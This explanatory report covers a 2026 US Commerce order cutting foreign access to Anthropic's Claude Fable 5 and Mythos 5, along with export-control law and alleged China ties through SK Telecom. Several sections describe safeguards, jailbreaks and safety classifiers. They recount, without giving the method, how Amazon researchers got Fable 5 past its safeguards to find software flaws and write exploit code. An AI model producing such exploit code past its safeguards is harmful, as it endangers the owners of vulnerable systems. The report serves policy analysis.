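# Government restrictions on access to frontier AI models: export controls, jailbreak conditions and compliance by global companies

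## How can a government restrict who uses an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial-intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, and most people use them over the internet, through a chat window or a programming tool. For several years the United States tried to slow the spread of this technology mainly by limiting which countries could buy the most advanced chips. On June 12, 2026, the Department of Commerce went further and ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Public access to Fable 5 returned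 on July 1.

### Weights and hosted access

Training an AI model produces billions of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Customers of Fable 5 have only hosted access, which means they send requests to a data center where the model runs and receive its answers. The weights stay on the servers of Anthropic or of a cloud company that sells the model on its behalf.

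Every request to a hosted model therefore passes through a computer whose operator can refuse it. The operator can quickly block one account, one country or the whole world. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, and Rozenshtein writes that the company had pulled both models within hours. Users had no copy of their own to keep using. Restoring access took more steps, because a hosted model can be offered through several services. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised access from July 1 on its own website and developer tools, with the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow "as quickly as possible".

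Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model without going through the developer, so the developer cannot cut off their access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that the risks of such a model spread "internationally and irreversibly" after release and that its safeguards are relatively easy to remove. A government could still forbid people to use published weights, but to enforce the ban it would have to find the people running them.

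### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Hosted access also lets a provider put checks between the user and the model. Developers use several safeguards to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. They train the model to refuse, run smaller AI systems called safety classifiers that block requests and answers they judge dangerous, and search past use for patterns of misuse. None of these measures is reliable alone, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that developers may need to combine several, an approach known as defense in depth. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as rewording a forbidden request or splitting it into steps that each look harmless. Many jailbreaks unlock only one task, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. To leave room for error, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some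 requests that are probably innocent, so stricter safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users. The company also holds that probably no developer can make a model fully jailbreak-proof, and its dispute with the government was largely about how much that matters.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Project Glasswing

By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it was unwilling to release to the public. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted people who would repair such flaws to have a head start over those who would exploit them. Its program, Project Glasswing, gives selected organizations access to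 Mythos models for defensive security work, which means finding weaknesses in software they build or maintain.

The program began on April 7 with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from over 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The expansion matters for what followed because it gave many more foreign organizations a tool with obvious offensive uses.

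A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on its answers) to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that more than 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, and that in those sessions it performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The company also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards kept.

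A set of filters separates the public product, Fable 5, from the restricted one, Mythos 5. A user who got past all of the filters would have something close to Mythos 5, which helps explain why a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 could lead to an order covering both.

The model names are easy to confuse. Mythos Preview came out in April, and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came out on the same day in June. The law firm HSF Kramer wrongly wrote in a client note that Mythos 5 came out in April and Fable 5 followed as a revised version.

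### Three kinds of restriction

The simplest restriction is for a government to have a provider revoke a named user's access. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing WIRED, reports that in early June the White House asked Anthropic to revoke access to Mythos for SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, over alleged ties to China. It adds that Anthropic complied immediately and that officials had not threatened export controls at that point. SK Telecom denies having ties to China. Such a request is easy for the provider to carry out because it only needs to know which account to close, and its other customers are unaffected.

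A government can also set conditions on a model's release, before most users have access to it. Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, invites developers to show certain advanced models to the federal government for up to 30 days before public release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Later that month, according to press reports summarized by the law firm HSF Kramer, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organizations while officials examined security concerns. The firm questions how voluntary such a process can be when developers that decline to take part may face last-minute export controls.

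The June 12 order restricted access by nationality. It applied to any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), including the company's own foreign employees. As with restrictions by place, the government defined a category of people and left the provider to work out who belonged to it. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. It could not identify the foreign nationals among them in the time it had, so it suspended access for everyone.

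### Nationality, location and ownership

A government can restrict access by the user's location, the user's nationality or the ownership of the user's employer, and these tests can give different results for the same person. A Canadian engineer who works in California for an American company passes the location and ownership tests but is excluded by a rule that admits only US nationals. An American colleague who uses the model from Shanghai passes on nationality and employer but fails on location. An American in Chicago who works for the local subsidiary of a Beijing group passes on nationality and location, and is excluded only if the rule takes the parent company into account.

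The tests also require different information. A provider can estimate a user's location from their device's network address and allow or block use accordingly, a practice called geofencing, although software that disguises the address can defeat it. Providers have no comparable method for checking citizenship. A login or payment card does not establish it, and in June Anthropic said that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

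A provider can use company records to check who owns each customer. Anthropic adopted an ownership test on its own initiative in September 2025. Its terms already barred use of its services in China and some other places, but companies from those places were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore barred organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region Anthropic does not serve, no matter where those organizations operate.

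In November 2026, the US government applied a similar idea to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to certain companies. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule governs remote use of the hardware and does not mention the individual user's nationality.

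### Export control in plain words

The interest in nationality comes from export law. An export control is a rule that requires government permission, called a license, before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. According to guidance from BIS (2024), whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, its destination, who the recipient is and what the recipient will do with it.

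The EAR also cover releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. Such a release is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's country. A laboratory in Boston may therefore need a license to show controlled designs to a Brazilian engineer. According to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees. The June order, as Anthropic reported it, instead used "foreign national", which in its everyday sense would include permanent residents.

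BIS can send a company an is-informed letter, which immediately requires it to get a license for whatever the letter covers. New export rules often go through a period of public comment, but these letters do not. The letter also explains how to apply for a license and how BIS will judge applications. A recipient that goes ahead without a license faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as anyone else who breaks the EAR. BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

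Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter to Anthropic. Writing on June 15, when the government had not yet published its legal basis, Rozenshtein thought the EAR was the most likely authority and pointed to the is-informed letter as the tool that lets BIS act without delay. Whether a person who only uses a hosted model receives an "export" is disputed.

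### Blocks on foreign models at home

Governments can also restrict their own people's use of foreign models. On January 30, 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to immediately limit their processing of Italian users' data, after the companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them (Garante privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Days later, Australia took the narrower step of banning DeepSeek from government devices (Insurance Journal, 2026).

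### Timeline, April to December 2026

- **April 7:** Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and gives its partners Claude Mythos Preview.
- **June 2:** The White House issues Executive Order 14409 on voluntary review before release. Anthropic expands Glasswing.
- **June 9:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- **June 12:** Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them worldwide.
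- **June 25:** News outlets report that the administration has asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.
- **June 26:** The government allows a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again.
- **June 30:** Commerce lifts the export controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returns for users around the world.
- **October 6:** Anthropic opens a three-tier Cyber Verification Program and moves Glasswing members into it.
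- **November 19:** The chip rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), takes effect, with public comment open through December and into January.

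## What did the US government order in June 2026?

On Friday, June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license to provide Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreigner. Both models had been out for three days. Much of what is known about those days comes from unnamed people close to Anthropic, Amazon or the White House, all of which had reasons to influence how the events were reported.

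### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched the models on Tuesday, June 9. It said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *The week that changed AI*, cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post traced the loss of trust to the growing membership of Project Glasswing, especially a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. On this account, the government was close to acting before Amazon said anything. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the Post relied on anonymous sources and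 is owned by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman.

After the launch, researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a way past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials scheduled on another subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-driven cyberattacks could endanger the financial system. Jassy and Bessent spoke the same day.

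Two people familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan that version. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a reprinted Financial Times report, dates Jassy's conversation with officials to Friday. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* dates it to Thursday, as Fortune does. It also reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

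Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had several tense calls with Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to a Politico report summarized in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites Politico's account that Bessent told Amodei directly during one call that it was a bad decision. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat".

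That deadline would have passed at 2:30 p.m., and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. On the Axios timeline, the 90 minutes applied to the earlier spoken demand, though some reports describe them as the time Anthropic had to comply with the export order. The order took effect immediately. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, President Trump approved the decision.

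By about 10 p.m. users everywhere, Americans included, had lost access. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

On Saturday David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, published the administration's account on X. Amodei spent the weekend on the phone trying to get the order reversed, and Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington. Officials told Axios that three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, would visit the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. A company spokesperson confirmed that technical staff had met officials there that day. The administration also scheduled meetings with the CIA and with the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the June 2 executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Herrera and Nolan report that by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement and the controls were still in place.

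### What the letter required

The Commerce Department did not announce the order or release its text, but Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter and published it on June 16. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Lutnick telling Amodei that "until further notice" Anthropic must apply for a license before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

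Anthropic had summarized this as a ban on "any foreign national". Lutnick's term, "foreign person", excludes permanent residents, and according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* it also includes organizations not incorporated in the United States. An Anthropic engineer in San Francisco with a green card could therefore have kept using Mythos 5, while a colleague on a temporary work visa could not. Early news reports that the order limited the models to US citizens overstated the restriction.

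The letter was also broader than Anthropic's summary in one respect. The words "any destination worldwide" refer to a place, so on a literal reading Anthropic needed a license to send the model to Paris even if the recipient was American.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a reposted trade-press article, goes through the kinds of transfer that the letter covered:

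- sending or taking the model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- passing it on within a single foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which is the deemed export that caught Anthropic's own staff

Every item on the list concerns a transfer of "the model". Customers with hosted access never receive the model, and lawyers later disputed whether the letter could apply to them.

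The order was an is-informed letter. Lutnick cited a section of the EAR on exports that could reach a foreign military's intelligence services, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the EAR citation is odd because that section concerns users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

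Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. It says the bureau's earlier letters about chips dealt with sales to particular customers in China.

The letter formally imposed a license requirement, but for Fable 5 the practical effect was a ban. The license was "individually-validated", meaning that it authorizes particular transactions, which suits a shipment of chips better than a service open to the public. Lutnick explained how to apply through BIS's online portal and warned of criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic went ahead without permission. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it in another letter.

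### Where the accounts conflict

Sacks made the administration's case on the record, and Anthropic made its own in its June 12 statement. Most of the other information came from unnamed people on each side.

| Disputed point | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | Sacks: it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted by Rozenshtein) | Company statement: it was narrow and turned up a few minor flaws that were already known |
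| Did the government agree to the launch? | Unnamed official: Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway (Axios) | The company: the government gave explicit approval (Axios) |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Unnamed official: hours of talks early on Friday (Axios) | Unnamed source: a 1 p.m. call with a 90-minute deadline (Axios) |
| Did officials explain the threat? | Officials felt that Amazon's findings gave them "proof" (Politico, relayed by IAPP) | Company statement: they gave only spoken evidence, and the letter had no specifics |
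| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Sacks: Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model | Unnamed source: the company did not refuse to resolve the issue (Axios) |

Most of the outsiders who read Amazon's report and spoke about it agreed with Anthropic about how serious the bypass was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask. Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many security experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted (Sy and Hudgins, *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*). He also noted that officials had released very little about what alarmed them, so nobody outside could check their case.

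Anthropic's first description was incomplete. On June 12, the company said only that the technique had identified flaws. On June 30, it acknowledged that the model had also written code demonstrating an attack on one of them, and added that weaker models could do the same. Working attack code is closer than a list of bugs to what the safeguards were meant to prevent.

Some reporting supports Anthropic's claim that the government approved the launch. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before its release. A source close to the company told Axios only that the government had received several notices of the June 9 date and had not objected. No law required approval, so "approval" may have meant little more than that no one objected. The official's complaint that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was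 possible is accurate but proves little, since Anthropic had said so publicly at launch.

The two accounts of Friday are harder to reconcile. If officials were urging Anthropic to withdraw the model early in the day, the 1 p.m. call cannot have been the first the company heard of their concern. Perhaps the earlier talks treated the bypass as a technical problem, and officials called it a national security threat only in the afternoon. Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask when the government had first raised its concerns. They also asked whether it had requested a pause or a fix before issuing the order, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts behind those concerns and a chance to respond. They requested answers by June 26.

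Anthropic knew more than its complaint about missing detail might suggest. Amazon had told the company about the bypass before Jassy told the government, and Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. But it had no written explanation from the government of why this finding endangered national security.

Whether Anthropic refused depends on what officials were asking for. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing a flaw of this type would take weeks of research, and that new ones might still appear. If so, Anthropic could not have fixed the model in 90 minutes, and a demand to fix or withdraw it in that time was in effect a demand to withdraw it. Anthropic evidently did not do that before the letter came. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the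 company had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. The source on Anthropic's side said that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue, which is a weaker claim than that it offered to withdraw the model. Anthropic was probably willing to work on a fix but thought the bypass too minor to justify withdrawing the model in the meantime.

Some of the officials' anger had little to do with the technical finding. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), titled after an administration official's remark, people on the government side complain that Anthropic did not know how to talk to this White House and had failed to honor the recent executive order. One source suggested that a change of attitude might be enough if the models could not be made impossible to jailbreak. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest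 AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". None of these complaints is about foreign military intelligence services, the risk that the regulation cited in the letter addresses.

Officials also differed on what would end the dispute. One told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could be enough, and Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back on general release once Anthropic fixed the problem. According to other press reports, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security experts consider impossible.

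### Amazon's several roles

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. It also supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to the Claude models through its cloud business. As one of the first members of Project Glasswing, Amazon had used Mythos for months before Fable 5 came out. Its researchers then tested Fable 5, and its chief executive took the results to the government.

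The shutdown hurt Amazon's business by taking a product off its cloud and threatening the value of its stake in Anthropic just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Amazon also has an interest in security, because it has many government customers and runs systems that attackers would like to break into. The company has said only that, for a large cloud provider, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that it does not share details of those discussions.

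It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the White House's request or on its own initiative, and Nolan, writing on June 14, could not establish which. Politico quoted a source familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. If officials did ask for feedback, Jassy was responding to a request rather than volunteering a complaint about a business partner.

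Jassy may not have wanted action against Anthropic in particular. The two people familiar with Amazon say he told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, and the Financial Times reported much the same. Sources on Amazon's side have an obvious interest in saying so, but if they are right, the administration narrowed a general warning to one company. An administration official told Axios that other developers' models did not pose the same threat because they had not passed the level set by Mythos.

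Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", one engineer told Fortune. Amazon stepped back from the negotiations between Anthropic and the government but later helped both review the evidence.

### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Critics suspected retaliation because the administration had already punished Anthropic that year. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February the administration designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business. The designation keeps Claude out of the military's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon.

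Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled it unlawful on August 28 and wrote that invoking national security is no "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). In Washington, where the case concerned a parallel designation under a different rule, a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon 2–1 on September 25 (Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), for the Associated Press). The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. By mid-October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026)). The court had not decided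 by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion about the June order by writing on X that the Pentagon had earlier kicked Anthropic "out of our building — forever" and that every passing day proved it right. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

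The administration denies any connection between the order and the Pentagon dispute. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a post in which Sacks wrote that people tying the two together "are wrong" and that the administration values Anthropic's technical abilities. A White House official told Axios that the two matters were "completely unrelated". In June, US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

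## What foreign ties were alleged?

WIRED identified the carrier SK Telecom as the South Korean company whose place in Project Glasswing had alarmed the White House. The Washington Post had reported the company's suspected ties to China on June 15 without naming it. The Post's sources were two anonymous White House officials, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

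### How SK Telecom gained and lost access

South Korea's government had been trying to join Glasswing since at least May. On May 11 its science ministry, foreign ministry and national intelligence service met Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global policy. Digital Today's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos* described the outlook as uncertain, partly because the White House opposed expanding the program, which SK Telecom had not yet joined.

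SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* lists four Korean organizations among those that joined in the June 2 expansion: SK Telecom, Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix and the government's Korea Internet & Security Agency. The science ministry confirmed the agency's access on June 3, according to Reuters' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. SK Telecom announced its membership a day later. Yoon, a reporter for the Korean outlet Edaily, wrote that the carrier wanted to make its telecommunications and AI systems more secure.

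*South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) gives the fullest retelling of the Post's story. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organizations with early access to Mythos, which officials had reviewed and approved. The company then disclosed that about 50 more had access, but did not name them for several days. Meanwhile, officials began to consider export controls. They eventually found the Korean carrier among the names.

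On this account, officials were thinking about export controls before they knew that a company with suspected Chinese ties was involved. They first complained that Anthropic had given out a powerful hacking tool without telling them who was getting it. Gizmodo instead describes the 111 as organizations that Anthropic was still planning to add. Either way, the 111 and the 50 total about 160, close to the roughly 150 that Anthropic announced on June 2, so the 50 may have been the part of the expansion that officials had not cleared.

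The White House asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. WIRED reported that officials did not threaten export controls at that point, while the Post reported that they had been considering such controls for weeks. Both reports can be true if officials kept their deliberations private. The cutoff seems to have stayed private too, since Korean coverage just after June 12 still listed SK Telecom among the companies that had lost access because of the export order.

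The reports do not give the exact date when Anthropic revoked SK Telecom's access. If it was before Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview on June 9, SK Telecom never had access to either of the models that the order covered.

Amazon's warning about Fable 5 came soon after. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, summarizing WIRED, says that the two incidents together led the White House to lose confidence in Anthropic. This loss of confidence is a more plausible reason for the June 12 order than continuing fear of SK Telecom, which no longer had access. Officials who already doubted how Anthropic chose its partners now heard that its public safeguards could fail, so they had less reason to accept its assurance that the failure was minor.

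An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House did not raise Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. This is consistent with the earlier request about SK Telecom, which was made in a separate conversation. If the spokesperson is right, officials acted partly on a suspicion that they had given Anthropic no chance to answer.

### Business in China

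Reports about the case conflated four claims: that SK Telecom does business in China, that its parent group does, that the Chinese government could have accessed Mythos through SK Telecom, and that it did.

SK Telecom does very little business in China. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the carrier's annual report, puts its 2024 revenue there at about $1.9 million and its staff at seven people. Its past dealings were much larger. In 2004 it formed a wireless joint venture called UNISK with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. Two years later it bought $1 billion of China Unicom bonds, which converted into a stake of about 6.6%. SK Telecom sold that stake in 2009 for $1.3 billion, but its 2025 filing with US regulators still lists an investment in UNISK worth about $17 million.

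The officials' best argument about SK Telecom itself is its joint venture with China Unicom. According to Heise's *Anthropic*, the Trump administration restricted investment in China Unicom over alleged links to the Chinese military, and the US telecommunications regulator shut it out of the American network. SK Telecom therefore still has a business partner that Washington treats as a security risk. Heise thinks this history justifies the scrutiny. It does justify asking questions, but SK Telecom's small holding in the joint venture gives China Unicom no obvious influence over SK Telecom's network or security staff in South Korea.

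SK Group, the conglomerate that SK Telecom belongs to, has far more at stake, since its affiliates have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. Tom's Hardware attributes the security concern to the group rather than to the carrier's own operations. Beijing could in principle threaten those businesses to demand a favor from another part of the group, but none of the reports describes such pressure. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the White House's treatment of SK hynix, which belongs to the same group and joined Glasswing in the same expansion. The reports mention a revocation only for SK Telecom. Officials may have had unpublished information about the carrier, or they may have considered a telephone network more sensitive.

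SK Telecom also has a large financial tie to Anthropic, in which it invested $100 million in 2023. On June 10, two days before the order, it said it had bought more shares in a later funding round, as reported by 박 (2026), in *SKT, 앤트로픽에 추가 투자…“엑시트 대신 협력 강화”*. SK Telecom valued its stake at 3.505 trillion won, or more than $2 billion, at the end of June, according to 전 (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법*. A stake that large gives the company a strong reason not to let Mythos leak. The investment may also have made Anthropic more inclined to trust SK Telecom, though there is no public evidence that it affected the vetting.

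SK Telecom told Asia Business Daily that there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China". That is too strong if taken literally, because the carrier's own filings show a Chinese joint venture. SK Telecom presumably meant that China has no control or improper influence over it, and nothing published contradicts that. South Korea's other two big carriers also denied being the company in the Post's story. One of them, LG Uplus, uses equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in its networks, but said it had never applied for Mythos.

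### Whether China could have used the access, and whether it did

A foreign government could gain access to a hosted model through a customer by stealing an employee's login, recruiting an employee or pressuring the owners. It might not need the model, because a stolen list of the unrepaired flaws a Glasswing member had found in its own systems would be valuable too.

A theft from SK Telecom is plausible, because the company had a massive data breach in April 2025 involving its subscribers' SIM cards. The Korea Times' *SK Telecom to resume accepting new subscribers* (2025) reports that the government stopped it from signing up new customers for about two months. The forecasting site FutureSearch links the breach to suspected Chinese hackers. The breach is arguably better evidence of risk than seven employees in China, yet the press accounts of the White House's suspicions do not mention it.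 However, it shows a security weakness rather than a foreign tie, and an American member with poor security would pose the same danger.

SK Telecom had access to Mythos for ten days at most, which left little time for anyone to exploit it. SBS Star reported that the Korean members had not yet begun practical use of the model. Because Mythos was hosted, cutting off the account ended the access, but it could not take back any answers the model had already given.

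The claim that China did gain access comes from Albergotti's report of June 13. One unnamed person said that the White House had imposed the controls partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it got in. After the Post's story appeared, Gizmodo suggested that Anthropic had simply given access to a company that the White House considered too close to China. If that is what the source meant, the "China-linked group" was SK Telecom, and the report is not evidence that anyone in Beijing used the model.

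FutureSearch estimates a roughly 20% chance that an entity with substantial links to China had meaningful access to Mythos before the order. The estimate is based on public reporting, so it adds no new evidence, and it allows for the possibility that classified intelligence shows more. The public record supports the two claims about business in China. Access through SK Telecom is conceivable, as it is through many other companies, but the public record contains no evidence that it happened.

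### The fear of foreign military intelligence

Lutnick gave a broader reason for the controls in his letter to Anthropic, which Reuters saw. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries the Reuters report that officials feared use by military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. An earlier version of the story, iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, adds that Lutnick considered the risk "unacceptable" and that it included diversion, in which a product goes to an acceptable customer and ends up with an unacceptable one. A Korean carrier passing Mythos to China would fit that description, but the passages reporters quoted do not mention SK Telecom.

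His concern has two parts, and one has more evidence behind it than the other. The first is that the models would be useful to a military intelligence service. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds a factual basis for this risk in what is publicly known about the models' offensive abilities. Such services break into foreign computer networks, and a model that finds unknown flaws and writes code to exploit them would speed up that work.

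The other part is that the models were likely to reach such a service, and the government has published almost nothing about this. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, the four members of Congress who wrote to him on June 18 asked for the factual basis of the finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other models, including those with published weights, had the same abilities. If some did, a foreign service could use them instead, and keeping it away from Anthropic's models would achieve less.

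### From one customer to every foreigner

Anthropic had already addressed the worry about SK Telecom with a simple step, blocking the carrier's access to Mythos. Extending the restriction to all foreigners did nothing more to keep the model from SK Telecom, but it cut off South Korea's internet security agency and companies in allied countries that nobody had accused of anything.

A serious argument for looking beyond one customer is that a foreign intelligence service would apply to Glasswing through a company that looked harmless. That company could quite possibly be in a friendly country, so a ban covering only China and Russia would miss it. Officials who no longer trusted Anthropic to spot such a company might well want to check each customer themselves, and a license requirement would let them do that.

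The argument works better for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Officials could review Glasswing's roughly 200 members one by one, but not Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users. Fable 5, the public model, also posed a different danger, because a spy who knew a working jailbreak would need only an ordinary account and no help from a company like SK Telecom.

Nationality is a poor test for either danger. A front company can incorporate in the United States and employ Americans, and a hacker can steal an American's login. The order also shut out Anthropic staff on work visas, whose backgrounds the company could check far more easily than an anonymous subscriber's.

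Commerce soon adopted a narrower approach. In a second letter on June 26, it said it had evaluated the "diversion risks" and dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The exemption included foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown. Access under the exemption therefore depended on a user's organization rather than their nationality.

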